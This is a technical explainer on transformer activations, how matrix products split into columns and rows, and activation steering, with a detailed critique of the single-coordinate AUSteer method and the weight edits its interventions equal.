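# Splitting transformer activations into single coordinates for interpretability and steering

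## Activations, weight matrices and steering: the background

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It represents each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer updates the vector, and the model uses the final one to predict the next token. These vectors are the model's activations, and they change with the prompt. The model multiplies them by large matrices of weights, which are fixed after training.

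Interpretability researchers study activations to find out how a model arrives at its output. Other researchers use activation steering, which means changing activations while the model runs to alter its behaviour without training its weights. Both groups usually treat an activation as a single object. But a vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,096 separate coordinates, each with a fixed place in the matrix multiplications before and after it, so researchers can also study or steer one coordinate at a time. Whether that is a good idea depends on what those numbers are, and understanding them takes some knowledge of how a transformer layer works.

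### One token through one layer

LLaMA2-7B is a convenient example. It is the smallest of the open models that Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) presented in *Llama 2*. Its abilities are dated, but researchers still test steering methods on its chat version. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, which introduced the single-coordinate method AUSteer. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists the newer models Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among those with the same kind of gated MLP, a component described below.

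When LLaMA2-7B processes the prompt "The capital of France is", it looks up the last token, "is", in its embedding matrix to get a vector of 4,096 numbers. Each of the model's 32 layers then adds to this vector rather than replacing it. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which many papers call an FFN (feed-forward network).

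Neither block receives the stream h in its raw form. A normalisation step called RMSNorm comes first, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. For a vector of d numbers it is

RMSNorm(h)_i = g_i · h_i / RMS(h), with RMS(h) = √((h_1² + … + h_d²) / d).

Here g_i is the learned gain for coordinate i. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling them. Zhang and Sennrich suspected that this subtraction was unnecessary. Across several models, they got comparable results without it and cut running time by 7% to 64%.

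The gains are harmless for analysis because one can multiply them into the next matrix without changing what the model computes, as Cancedda (2024) does in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*. Dividing by RMS(h) is harder to handle because RMS(h) depends on every coordinate. With the gains set to 1, the two-number vector (3, 4) becomes about (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the first number gives (6, 4), which becomes about (1.18, 0.78). The second value falls by almost a third even though its input stayed the same. In a stream of 4,096 numbers, the effect is still present but much smaller, unless the changed coordinate is very large.

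**Attention.** This is the block that moves information between tokens. It consists of 32 heads that work side by side, each with its own query, key and value matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. All three turn a normalised stream vector of 4,096 numbers into one of 128. Writing x_i for the normalised stream at position i, a head computes

q_i = W_Q x_i, k_j = W_K x_j, v_j = W_V x_j

for the current position i and for every position j up to and including i. The dot product of q_i and k_j, divided by √128, gives a raw score for each position j. A softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. (LLaMA2 also builds token positions into the queries and keys, which makes no difference to what follows.) The head output is the average of the value vectors v_j under these weights, so it too has 128 numbers. If the weight on "France" is high, the head output at "is" consists mostly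 of whatever W_V extracted from the stream at "France".

A head output is too narrow to add to the stream directly. The output matrix W_O takes the 32 head outputs, stacked into one vector of 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, and maps them to the vector that the block adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that we get the same vector if we cut W_O into 32 submatrices, multiply each head output by its own submatrix, and add up the results. The heads therefore contribute independently, so we can speak of what a single head adds.

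**The MLP.** This block works on one token at a time. After another RMSNorm it computes

MLP(h) = W_down (φ(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h),

where h now stands for the normalised stream. W_gate and W_up each expand its 4,096 numbers to 11,008. The function φ acts on every number separately; in LLaMA2 it is SiLU, which multiplies a number z by the logistic function of z, so that large positive values pass almost unchanged and large negative ones end up near zero. The sign ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. One branch thus sets how much of the other gets through, hence "gated". W_down brings the 11,008 products back to 4,096 numbers, and the block adds these to the stream. Older transformers made do with two matrices and no gate, and Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced this version with three. The MLP is where most of the model's weights are: about 135 million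 per layer in LLaMA2-7B, against 67 million in the four attention matrices.

The literature doesn't name the 11,008 products consistently. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, reserve "neuron" for a value that has gone through an elementwise nonlinearity. By that definition, only the 11,008 coordinates of the MLP's hidden layer are neurons. When Feng and colleagues report steering the 4,096 dimensions of an FFN, they mean the MLP output, after W_down, and not the neurons.

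After the last layer, the model applies a final RMSNorm and then the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the normalised stream is that token's score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write it as the contribution of the embedding plus one term for every head and every MLP, ignoring the final normalisation.

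A matrix that takes a vector as its input is a reader of that vector, and a matrix that produces it is a writer. For LLaMA2-7B they line up like this:

| Vector | Width | Writers | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4,096 | embedding matrix, every W_O, every W_down | W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate, W_up, W_U (each after RMSNorm) |
| Head output | 128 | W_V (averaged over positions) | that head's part of W_O |
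| MLP hidden layer (neurons) | 11,008 | W_gate and W_up, through φ and ⊙ | W_down |
| MLP output | 4,096 | W_down | none directly; it goes into the stream |

Elhage et al. and Feng et al. use column vectors, so a matrix acts as y = Wx, while Ferrando et al. and Cancedda use row vectors and write y = xW. A column of the matrix in the first notation is a row in the second, so readers should check which notation each paper uses before comparing them.

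### Coordinates, directions and rotation

A coordinate is one number in a vector, such as the 1,700th entry of the stream. A direction is a unit vector u, usually with nonzero entries in all 4,096 places. The amount of h that lies along u is the dot product u · h, a weighted sum of all the coordinates of h. Each coordinate is also a direction, whose u has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, but most directions are not coordinates, since a stream has 4,096 coordinates and infinitely many directions. Much interpretability work looks for concepts among directions in general, for instance with sparse autoencoders, which are trained networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

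The coordinates of a vector depend on the choice of axes, or basis. Rotating the basis changes the coordinates but not the vector itself. For example, multiplying h = (3, 4) by a matrix with the single row w = (1, 2) gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along h, then h becomes (5, 0) and w becomes (2.2, 0.4). The result is still 5 × 2.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 11, and the length of h is still 5. The rotation changes all four coordinates and makes one of them zero, but it doesn't affect anything computed from the result.

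The same change can be made to the residual stream of a whole model. We can multiply the RMSNorm gains into the readers, choose any 4,096 × 4,096 rotation matrix R, and replace every writer W with RW and every reader W with WRᵀ. Since RᵀR is the identity matrix, the two changes cancel wherever a reader meets the stream. Rotation also leaves RMSNorm's scaling unchanged, because the root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves. The new model gives the same answer to every prompt, apart from rounding errors, but its 1,700th stream coordinate is now a mixture of all the old ones. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture does not single out any set of axes.

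This fails inside the MLP. The simplest nonlinearity sets negative numbers to zero, so it turns (3, −4) into (3, 0). Rotating the vector first, as in the example above, gives (−1.4, −4.8), which the nonlinearity turns into (0, 0). No later rotation can recover the 3. Because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, it ties the computation to particular axes, which is why Ferrando and colleagues consider neurons more likely than other coordinates to have individual meanings.

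For the residual stream, the argument shows only that the architecture gives no reason for single coordinates to be special. Training might still make them special. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that, contrary to the prediction, the axes are not arbitrary in practice, and tentatively attributes this to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

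### Steering with a difference of means

The simplest form of activation steering adds a fixed vector to an activation while the model runs:

h → h + αv.

The steering vector v gives the direction of the change and the number α its strength; a negative α pushes the other way. To find v, researchers use contrastive pairs, that is, pairs of texts that differ in the property they want to control and in as little else as possible. They run the model on both texts of every pair, record the activation at the same place, subtract, and average:

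v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻),

where h⁺ comes from the text with the property, h⁻ from its partner, and the sum runs over all N pairs. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) still refers to this difference of means as the standard recipe.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known form of the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. An earlier technique used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts, and they averaged this difference over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Both texts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, and the activation is taken from the residual stream at the letter. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Subtracting one activation from the other should cancel whatever the two texts share,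 but it does not cancel the letters. The activations always separated by letter, so if the wanted answer were always (A), the resulting vector would partly encode "A".

They then added v at every token position after the user's prompt. In the chat model with 13 billion parameters, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, accepting changes to oneself) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But adding the vector for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers also degraded the quality of free text, which limits the useful range of α.

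Steering experiments benefit from a control because a model may react to any large disturbance. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) therefore compares the steering vector with random vectors of the same length.

Each entry of the steering vector v is an average of measured differences and will almost never be exactly zero, so adding αv to the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B changes all 4,096 coordinates at once. Steering the output of an attention head changes all 128 of its coordinates. Feng and colleagues call this block-level steering and observe that most existing methods work this way. They object that a block's activation mixes coordinates that help with a task with others that are irrelevant or harmful to it, and that the steering vector changes them all.

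The number of coordinates an intervention changes depends on the choice of axes, which weakens that objection somewhat. If we rotate the axes of the residual stream so that the first one points along v, the same intervention changes one coordinate and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. If the model's original axes are arbitrary, there is no reason to expect steering along a few of them to work better than steering along a few random directions. But choosing the right axes could make steering more precise if the originals are not arbitrary.

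Single coordinates raise three questions. What does a coordinate correspond to in the weights, and when is changing it the same as editing a matrix? Does a coordinate mean anything by itself, or only as part of the whole vector? Does steering a few coordinates work better than steering all of them? Feng and colleagues claim that it does for AUSteer, which selects and rescales at most 100.

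## How a matrix product splits into columns and rows

Most of the arithmetic in a transformer consists of products y = Wx, where x is a vector of activations and W is a weight matrix. Each coordinate of the output is a sum over the coordinates of the input:

y_j = Σ_i W_ji x_i.

We can group these terms in two ways. If we fix j, they form the dot product of x with row j of the matrix:

y_j = W_j,: · x,

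where the colon stands for "all entries". If we fix i instead and collect everything that x_i contributes to the output, we get column i multiplied by x_i. The whole output is then a weighted sum of columns:

y = Σ_i x_i W_:,i.

The matrix W = [[2, −1], [0, 3]], whose rows are (2, −1) and (0, 3), maps x = (1, 2) to y = Wx = (0, 6). By rows, y_1 = 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0 and y_2 = 0 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 6. By columns, y = 1 × (2, 0) + 2 × (−1, 3) = (2, 0) + (−2, 6) = (0, 6). Both calculations use the same four multiplications.

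The row version shows where an output coordinate comes from. Here y_1 is zero because the contributions from the two inputs cancel. The column version shows what happens when an input coordinate changes. Raising x_2 from 2 to 3 adds one more copy of (−1, 3), so y becomes (−1, 9). The change would be the same for any value of x_1.

AUSteer starts from the column version. Feng and colleagues call each column W_:,i an atomic unit, or AU, and treat x_i as its coefficient, so changing x_i changes how much of that column enters the output. In a footnote they distinguish AUs from the rows of W, which they say correspond to traditional neurons. The distinction is sound because a row is used to compute one output coordinate, while a column determines how one input coordinate affects the whole output. But this use of "neuron" is looser than Ferrando and colleagues' definition, since every weight matrix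 has rows, not just the two that feed the MLP's hidden layer.

### The row before a coordinate and the column after it

Many activations sit between two matrices. If z = Ax and y = Bz, then row i of A sets the value of z_i, and column i of B is what each unit of z_i adds to y. Putting the two together gives

BA = Σ_i B_:,i A_i,:,

which has one term for each coordinate of z. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, apply this identity to attention heads. In LLaMA2-7B it splits the product of a head's W_O and W_V into 128 terms, one per coordinate of the head output. Dar and colleagues call the vectors in these terms subheads.

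The table lists the rows and columns that belong to coordinate i of each vector in LLaMA2-7B, with matrices acting as y = Wx.

| Coordinate i of | Rows that write it | Columns that read it |
|---|---|---|
| Head output (128) | row i of the head's W_V, averaged over positions by the attention weights | column i of the head's part of W_O |
| MLP hidden layer (11,008) | row i of W_gate and row i of W_up, combined through φ and ⊙ | column i of W_down |
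| MLP output (4,096) | row i of W_down | none of its own; it adds to coordinate i of the stream |
| Residual stream (4,096) | row i of the embedding matrix and of every earlier W_O and W_down | column i of every later W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_gate and W_up, and of W_U, each after RMSNorm |

Coordinates match up with weight vectors most simply in the MLP's hidden layer. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) defines a neuron in a gated MLP by three weight vectors: its two input rows and its output column. A coordinate of the residual stream involves many more, and no single row or column corresponds to it. After layer 20 of LLaMA2-7B, 41 rows have contributed to each coordinate, one from the embedding matrix and two from each layer. Another 61 columns will read it, five in each of the remaining 12 layers and one in W_U.

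AUSteer's terminology doesn't fit the MLP output well. An AU is a column of a matrix, and its coefficient is a coordinate of the matrix's input vector. But no matrix takes the MLP output directly as input, and the only slice that belongs to one of its coordinates alone is a row of W_down. AUSteer's "FFN" coordinates come from the MLP output, not the hidden layer, so steering one doesn't adjust the coefficient of a W_down column. This matters because the research that Feng and colleagues cite to explain their results is largely about those columns.

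### MLP columns as value vectors

In the older MLP without a gate, the block's output is

MLP(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, with m_i = φ(k_i · x),

where k_i is row i of the first matrix and v_i is column i of W_down. This resembles attention with a fixed set of keys and values. The model compares the input with each key k_i, and the strength of the match determines how much of the value vector v_i it adds to the stream. Unlike attention weights, the coefficients m_i don't have to sum to 1. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the original Transformer authors had already pointed out this resemblance in 2017.

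In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied what a trained model's keys and values contain. They sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer language model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each key, they retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the texts. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as a shared last word, and patterns in the upper layers were more often about a topic.

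To interpret the values, they multiplied each v_i by the model's output embedding matrix (its W_U), which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the highest-scoring token was the one that came next in the text that most activated that vector's key. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the agreement rose to as much as 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess, so most value vectors failed this test even in the best layers. One value vector in layer 15 had "each" as its top token, and "each" was the next word in 68% of the 50 texts that most activated its key.

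### Projecting a column onto the vocabulary

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out what this multiplication means. Suppose that neuron i adds m_i v_i to the stream x and that the result goes straight to the unembedding matrix. Let e_w be the row of W_U for token w. The logit of w then becomes

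e_w · (x + m_i v_i) = e_w · x + m_i (e_w · v_i).

The second term, the neuron's contribution, is the product of a static part, e_w · v_i, which depends only on the weights, and a dynamic part, m_i, which depends on the prompt. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, adding this term multiplies the unnormalised probability of w by exp(m_i (e_w · v_i)). For example, if the static part is 0.5 and m_i is 3, the probability of w relative to a token whose static part is zero increases by a factor of about 4.5.

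Researchers can therefore compute W_U v_i once, without running the model, and sort the vocabulary by score. When m_i is positive, the column promotes the tokens at the top of the list. In a gated MLP, m_i can also be negative, and the column then suppresses the tokens at the top and promotes those at the bottom.

Geva and colleagues applied this to 12-layer GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and to the model from their earlier study. For ten randomly chosen value vectors per layer, annotators looked for concepts shared by at least four of the top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi" near the top. In GPT-2, 37% of the top tokens belonged to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. In the other model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%. Annotators thus found patterns in random vectors too, though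 less often, and most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fitted no concept.

The same annotators examined the complete MLP outputs, each of which is a sum over thousands of columns. With stopwords and punctuation excluded, 11.8% of the top tokens in GPT-2 belonged to a concept, compared with 36.7% for single columns. This is good evidence that W_down columns are easier to interpret than their sum, but not that we can predict the sum from individual columns. In the 2020 study, the top token of a layer's output differed from the top token of every value vector in that layer in at least 68% of the examples.

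In 2022, Geva and colleagues also used the projection to steer GPT-2. They picked ten value vectors by hand with top tokens such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3. On 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they instead chose ten vectors with an automatic toxicity scorer, the toxic share fell only to 52.7%. Changing a few coordinates, in this case neurons, could therefore change the model's behaviour substantially, but the effect depended heavily on which neurons they chose.

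### From MLP columns to all weights

Dar and colleagues extended the method to the rest of the model. They project the columns of W_O in the same way as value vectors, because both write to the residual stream. Projecting a row that reads the stream shows which tokens' embeddings would have a large dot product with that row.

Their evidence comes mostly from GPT-2 and is more mixed than the general framework suggests. They published examples of MLP keys and values that share a topic, such as months or organs, but sampled them from the roughly 5% of pairs whose top-100 token lists overlap by at least 15%. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the last three layers of a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews and projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. The changes in W_Q, W_K, W_V and the MLP keys often gave words like "amazing" and "masterpiece". The changes in W_O and the MLP values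 did not, which is surprising because these matrices write to the residual stream.

Feng and colleagues cite both lines of work for their claim that different AUs control different distributions over output tokens. For coordinate i of a head output, the corresponding calculation multiplies column i of the head's W_O by W_U. This gives each coordinate its own ranking of tokens, so the explanation is at least plausible for head outputs.

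Splitting by coordinate works less well for the MLP output. Adding 1 to coordinate i of that vector adds 1 to coordinate i of the residual stream, and the projection of this change is column i of W_U. Every layer uses the same W_U, so coordinate 1,300 has the same ranking of tokens in layer 17 as in layer 20. If steering it has a different effect in the two layers, the difference must come from the size of the activation or from something the projection leaves out.

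### What the projection ignores

First, the formula omits the later layers. It assumes that the stream goes straight from the neuron to W_U, but after layer 20 of LLaMA2-7B, 60 other matrices read the stream and can respond to the change. Geva and colleagues (2020) describe the assumption that all layers share one embedding space as naive, and suggest that its failure may explain the near-zero agreement in the lower layers. The assumption is harmless for a neuron in the last layer, since only the final normalisation comes between it and W_U.

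The second omission is that normalisation, which Dar and colleagues leave out because it changes the magnitude of an update but not its direction. This is reasonable if we only want to rank tokens, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps their order. But the division does change the tokens' probabilities. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first is about 7.4 times as likely as the second, and halving both logits reduces the ratio to 2.7.

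Some neurons affect the logits almost entirely through the final LayerNorm. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 whose output columns are unusually long but barely affect the logits directly, because W_U maps them to almost zero. These neurons make the stream vector longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink.

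Stolfo and colleagues tested this by setting each neuron to its average value, once with LayerNorm's scale allowed to change and once with it frozen. For 100 random neurons, the two effects were about the same. For six of the suspected confidence neurons, freezing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all. They found a similar group in LLaMA2-7B. These neurons would look unimportant in a vocabulary projection.

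A later experiment supports the explanation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares the original GPT-2 Medium with a version that has no LayerNorm. Disabling the top three confidence neurons in the original lowers the entropy of its predictions (their uncertainty) by over 3% and changes its loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, neither number changes.

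### Later tests of the token lists

Researchers still use the decomposition into value vectors, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). But the top tokens of a single weight vector may not describe it well. Avrahamy and colleagues argue that most neurons mix several concepts, so a neuron's list of top tokens mixes them too.

Their method, ROTATE, looks for the components of that mixture using kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and most have scores near the average. Neurons that earlier work had linked to a single concept tend to have high kurtosis. In LLaMA2-7B, the median one had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers. ROTATE starts from one weight vector and searches for nearby directions with higher kurtosis, without using any text or running the model. Each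 time it finds a direction, it ignores that direction's most prominent tokens in later searches.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the method on 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each direction in words, then wrote some texts that should activate the neuron and some that should not. For 46% to 71% of the directions, depending on the layer, the first set activated the neuron significantly more than the second. The same was true of 33% to 49% of directions from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% of those from a random baseline. On Gemma-2, a simpler method that repeatedly takes the top tokens from the vector's own projection did no better than chance.

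This last result is a reason not to interpret a weight vector by its top tokens alone. It doesn't directly refute the 2022 findings, because the test used the neurons' rows in W_gate, which determine when a neuron is active, whereas Geva and colleagues projected the columns that determine its effect.

### The split is exact but not unique

The column formula holds exactly for every matrix and every input. It also holds after a change of axes. For any rotation matrix R, RRᵀ is the identity matrix, so

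Wx = (WR)(Rᵀx).

The right-hand side is again a matrix times a vector, so we can split it into columns as before. But the columns are now those of WR, and their coefficients are the coordinates of Rᵀx.

Consider the earlier example with a rotation of 45 degrees, R = (1/√2) [[1, −1], [1, 1]]. The new coefficients are Rᵀx = (3/√2, 1/√2), or about (2.12, 0.71). The new matrix is WR = (1/√2) [[1, −3], [3, 3]], with columns of about (0.71, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12). Multiplying each column by its coefficient gives

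(1.5, 4.5) + (−1.5, 1.5) = (0, 6).

The new axes give the same output but divide it into two different parts. With the original axes, the parts were (2, 0) and (−2, 6), so the first coordinate had no effect on y_2. With the new axes, both coordinates affect y_2, and the first accounts for three quarters of it. The original coordinates are therefore one of infinitely many ways to divide the output.

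Other ways to split the product can be more informative. Stolfo and colleagues split W_U with a singular value decomposition, which chooses the axes so that the columns of the rotated matrix are perpendicular. Some of those columns were almost zero, which is how they identified the directions the confidence neurons use.

The nonlinearity in the MLP's hidden layer is a good reason to keep the original axes, but W_down can still be interpreted in more than one way. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) contrasts the view of Geva and colleagues, in which each neuron has its own key and value, with one in which the entire hidden vector is a single key and W_down maps it to a single value. The second view doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

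A rotation of the residual stream, by contrast, leaves the static score e_w · v_i unchanged because it rotates both vectors together. The token lists of value vectors are therefore evidence that the hidden layer's axes are meaningful, but they are not evidence about the stream's axes. AUSteer steers head outputs and MLP outputs, neither of which has an elementwise nonlinearity to fix its axes, so the column formula alone is no reason to prefer their original coordinates to rotated ones.

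## When scaling one coordinate equals editing one column or row

Steering a coordinate x_i is equivalent to editing a column of the weights for attention head outputs and MLP neurons. For MLP outputs the equivalent is a row, and almost no coordinate of the residual stream has an equivalent row or column. Where one exists, a one-time edit of the weights can replace the intervention and give the same answers to every prompt. Feng and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that their analysis holds uniformly for attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream. They call steering x_i "equivalent" to steering column W_:,i because x_i is that column's coefficient in the column formula.

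For a single matrix, the proof takes one line. Suppose y = Wx and we multiply x_i by a factor s. The term for coordinate i becomes

(s x_i) W_:,i = x_i (s W_:,i),

so we get the same y if we leave x alone and multiply column i by s. In the previous section's example, with columns (2, 0) and (−1, 3) and the input (1, 2), raising the second coordinate from 2 to 3 changed the output to (−1, 9). Multiplying the second column by 1.5 instead gives 1 × (2, 0) + 2 × (−1.5, 4.5), which is also (−1, 9).

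We can also make the edit one step earlier. If x = Au for a matrix A and vector u, then x_i is the dot product of row i of A with u, so multiplying that row by s multiplies x_i by s.

The column edit works only if no component other than W takes x as input, because any other such component would still receive the unscaled x_i. The row edit works only if A alone determines x_i, with no nonlinearity between A's output and x_i. When an edit's condition holds, the rest of the model receives the same values it would receive from the steered activation, so all later effects are the same apart from rounding errors.

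### Head outputs

In LLaMA2-7B, each head's output feeds only into that head's part of W_O, so scaling coordinate i of the output by s is the same as scaling column i of that submatrix by s. It is also the same as scaling row i of the head's part of W_V by s. Coordinate i of the output is the weighted average Σ_j a_j v_j,i, where a_j is the attention weight on position j and v_j,i is coordinate i of the value vector there. Scaling the row multiplies every v_j,i, and therefore the average, by s. The attention weights stay the same because the head computes them from W_Q and W_K.

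AUSteer's head variant steers these coordinates, 128 per head in LLaMA2-7B. Its atomic units are thus columns of W_O, just as the definition requires.

Editing a row of W_V works in fewer models than editing a column of W_O. Gemma 2 and Qwen3, which Feng and colleagues also test, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one W_V. Editing a row of the shared matrix would scale coordinate i in every head of the group. Each column of W_O belongs to only one head, so the column edit still works in these models.

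### MLP neurons

Neuron i of a gated MLP has the value φ(g_i) u_i, where g_i is the dot product of the normalised stream with row i of W_gate and u_i is its dot product with row i of W_up. Only W_down takes this value as input, so scaling the neuron by s is equivalent to scaling column i of W_down by s. Scaling row i of W_up by s has the same effect, since φ(g_i) (s u_i) = s φ(g_i) u_i.

Scaling row i of W_gate by s does not scale the neuron by s, because φ(s g_i) generally differs from s φ(g_i). With SiLU and g_i = 1, doubling the row raises the gate's value from 0.731 to 1.762, a factor of 2.41. With g_i = −1, doubling the row moves the gate's value from −0.269 to −0.238, which makes the neuron slightly weaker. The gate's value nearly doubles when g_i is near zero or large and positive, but an exact edit would have to double it for every input.

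In older MLPs without a gate, the output of the neuron's single input row goes through the nonlinearity, so whether scaling the row is exact depends on the nonlinearity. With ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, scaling the row by a positive s is exact. With GPT-2's smooth GELU, only scaling the neuron's column of W_down is exact.

We can scale one of these coordinates exactly by editing either its row or its column, so the two edits can cancel. If we double row i of W_up and halve column i of W_down, neuron i becomes twice as large on every token, but the model's outputs stay the same. The same is true of W_V and W_O. The size of one of these coordinates is therefore uninformative unless we also know the length of the column it multiplies. Multiplying a coordinate by a fixed factor has the same effect in both versions of the model, but adding a fixed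 amount to the neuron has half as much effect after the doubling.

### MLP outputs

Coordinate i of the MLP output is the dot product of row i of W_down with the activations of the 11,008 neurons, so scaling the coordinate by s is the same as scaling that row by s. There is no equivalent column edit, because no matrix multiplies the MLP output directly.

AUSteer's MLP variant steers this vector. Feng and colleagues count 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 atomic units in LLaMA2-7B. If the units were columns of W_down, there would be 11,008 per layer and 352,256 in total.

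The number 4,096 would also fit the columns of W_gate and W_up, whose coefficients are the coordinates of the MLP's normalised input. Scaling coordinate i means scaling column i in both matrices or, more simply, scaling the RMSNorm gain g_i. But the figure captions label the steering site "FFN output", so the exact counterpart is a row of W_down and not a column, as AUSteer's definition requires.

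Scaling a column of W_down changes 4,096 weights, which make up one neuron's value vector. Scaling a row changes 11,008 weights, one entry in each of the layer's value vectors. When Feng and colleagues steer coordinate 1,300 of the MLP output in layer 20, they multiply the amount that every neuron in the layer writes to that coordinate, rather than strengthening any neuron as a whole.

Other architectures complicate this further. Gemma 2 applies an extra RMSNorm to each block's output before adding it to the stream. Scaling a coordinate before this RMSNorm equals scaling a row of W_down, while scaling it afterwards equals scaling that coordinate's gain in the RMSNorm. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many separate MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, another of AUSteer's test models, has 128 MLPs per layer. To scale coordinate i of their combined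 output, we must scale row i of W_down in all 128.

### Coordinates of the residual stream

Doubling coordinate i of the stream after layer 20 of LLaMA2-7B is not equivalent to doubling column i in each of the 61 matrices that later read it. Those matrices also read whatever layers 21 to 32 add to coordinate i, so the column edit would double that too. Doubling the coordinate also changes RMS(h), which the column edit would leave at its old value.

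The other attempt is to double row i in each of the 41 matrices that have written to the stream. This fails because layers 1 to 20 also read the stream, so changing coordinate i in their inputs would change their outputs. The underlying problem is that the stream passes from one layer to the next by addition, so there is no matrix on that path to edit.

There are exceptions at both ends of the model. Before layer 1, the residual stream contains only the token embedding, so scaling coordinate i is the same as scaling row i of the embedding matrix. After layer 32, only the final RMSNorm and W_U remain, so scaling coordinate i gives the same logits as scaling column i of W_U, up to a common positive factor. The most likely token is therefore the same, but the probabilities differ.

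Removing a coordinate everywhere is another special case. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes projection steering, which subtracts the stream's component along a chosen direction in all layers, and derives an equivalent edit to the matrix that writes to the stream. If the direction is coordinate axis i and we remove it after the embedding and after every block, the edit is exact and sets row i to zero in every matrix that writes to the stream. In LLaMA2-7B, that means zeroing 65 rows: one in the embedding matrix and one in each of the 32 W_O and 32 W_down matrices.

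The table summarises the exact edits for multiplying one coordinate by a fixed factor in LLaMA2-7B.

| Coordinate i of | Edit on the writing side | Edit on the reading side |
|---|---|---|
| Head output | row i of the head's W_V | column i of the head's part of W_O |
| MLP hidden layer (neurons) | row i of W_up, but not of W_gate | column i of W_down |
| MLP output | row i of W_down | none |
| Normalised input of the MLP | gain g_i of the RMSNorm | column i of both W_gate and W_up |
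| Stream before layer 1 | row i of the embedding matrix | none |
| Stream between two later layers | none | none |

Feng and colleagues are therefore wrong to extend the equivalence to the residual stream, although researchers can still apply their method there. The site matters when researchers compare methods. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) test 23 steering methods and baselines, including AUSteer, on two Gemma 2 models. They apply all single-site interventions to the residual stream at layer 20, where multiplying a coordinate has no exact counterpart in the weights.

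### AUSteer's update as a permanent edit

AUSteer replaces a selected coordinate x_i with

x_i + γ_i x_i = (1 + γ_i) x_i.

AUSteer computes γ_i once, from contrastive pairs, and uses the same value for every prompt, so the factor 1 + γ_i is constant. Feng and colleagues call the method adaptive because the amount it adds, γ_i x_i, is proportional to the activation. If AUSteer applies the factor at every token, steering is equivalent to rescaling at most 100 columns of W_O or rows of W_down in the original model. We could save the edited weights and run the model without any steering code.

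These edits would be large. The size of γ_i is a strength setting α multiplied by the share of contrastive pairs in which the coordinate differs in its more common direction. This share is at least one half, ignoring ties. Feng and colleagues report best values of α from 8 to 100. With α = 15 and a share of 0.9, the factor 1 + γ_i is 14.5 if the coordinate is usually higher in the good examples, and −12.5 if it is usually lower.

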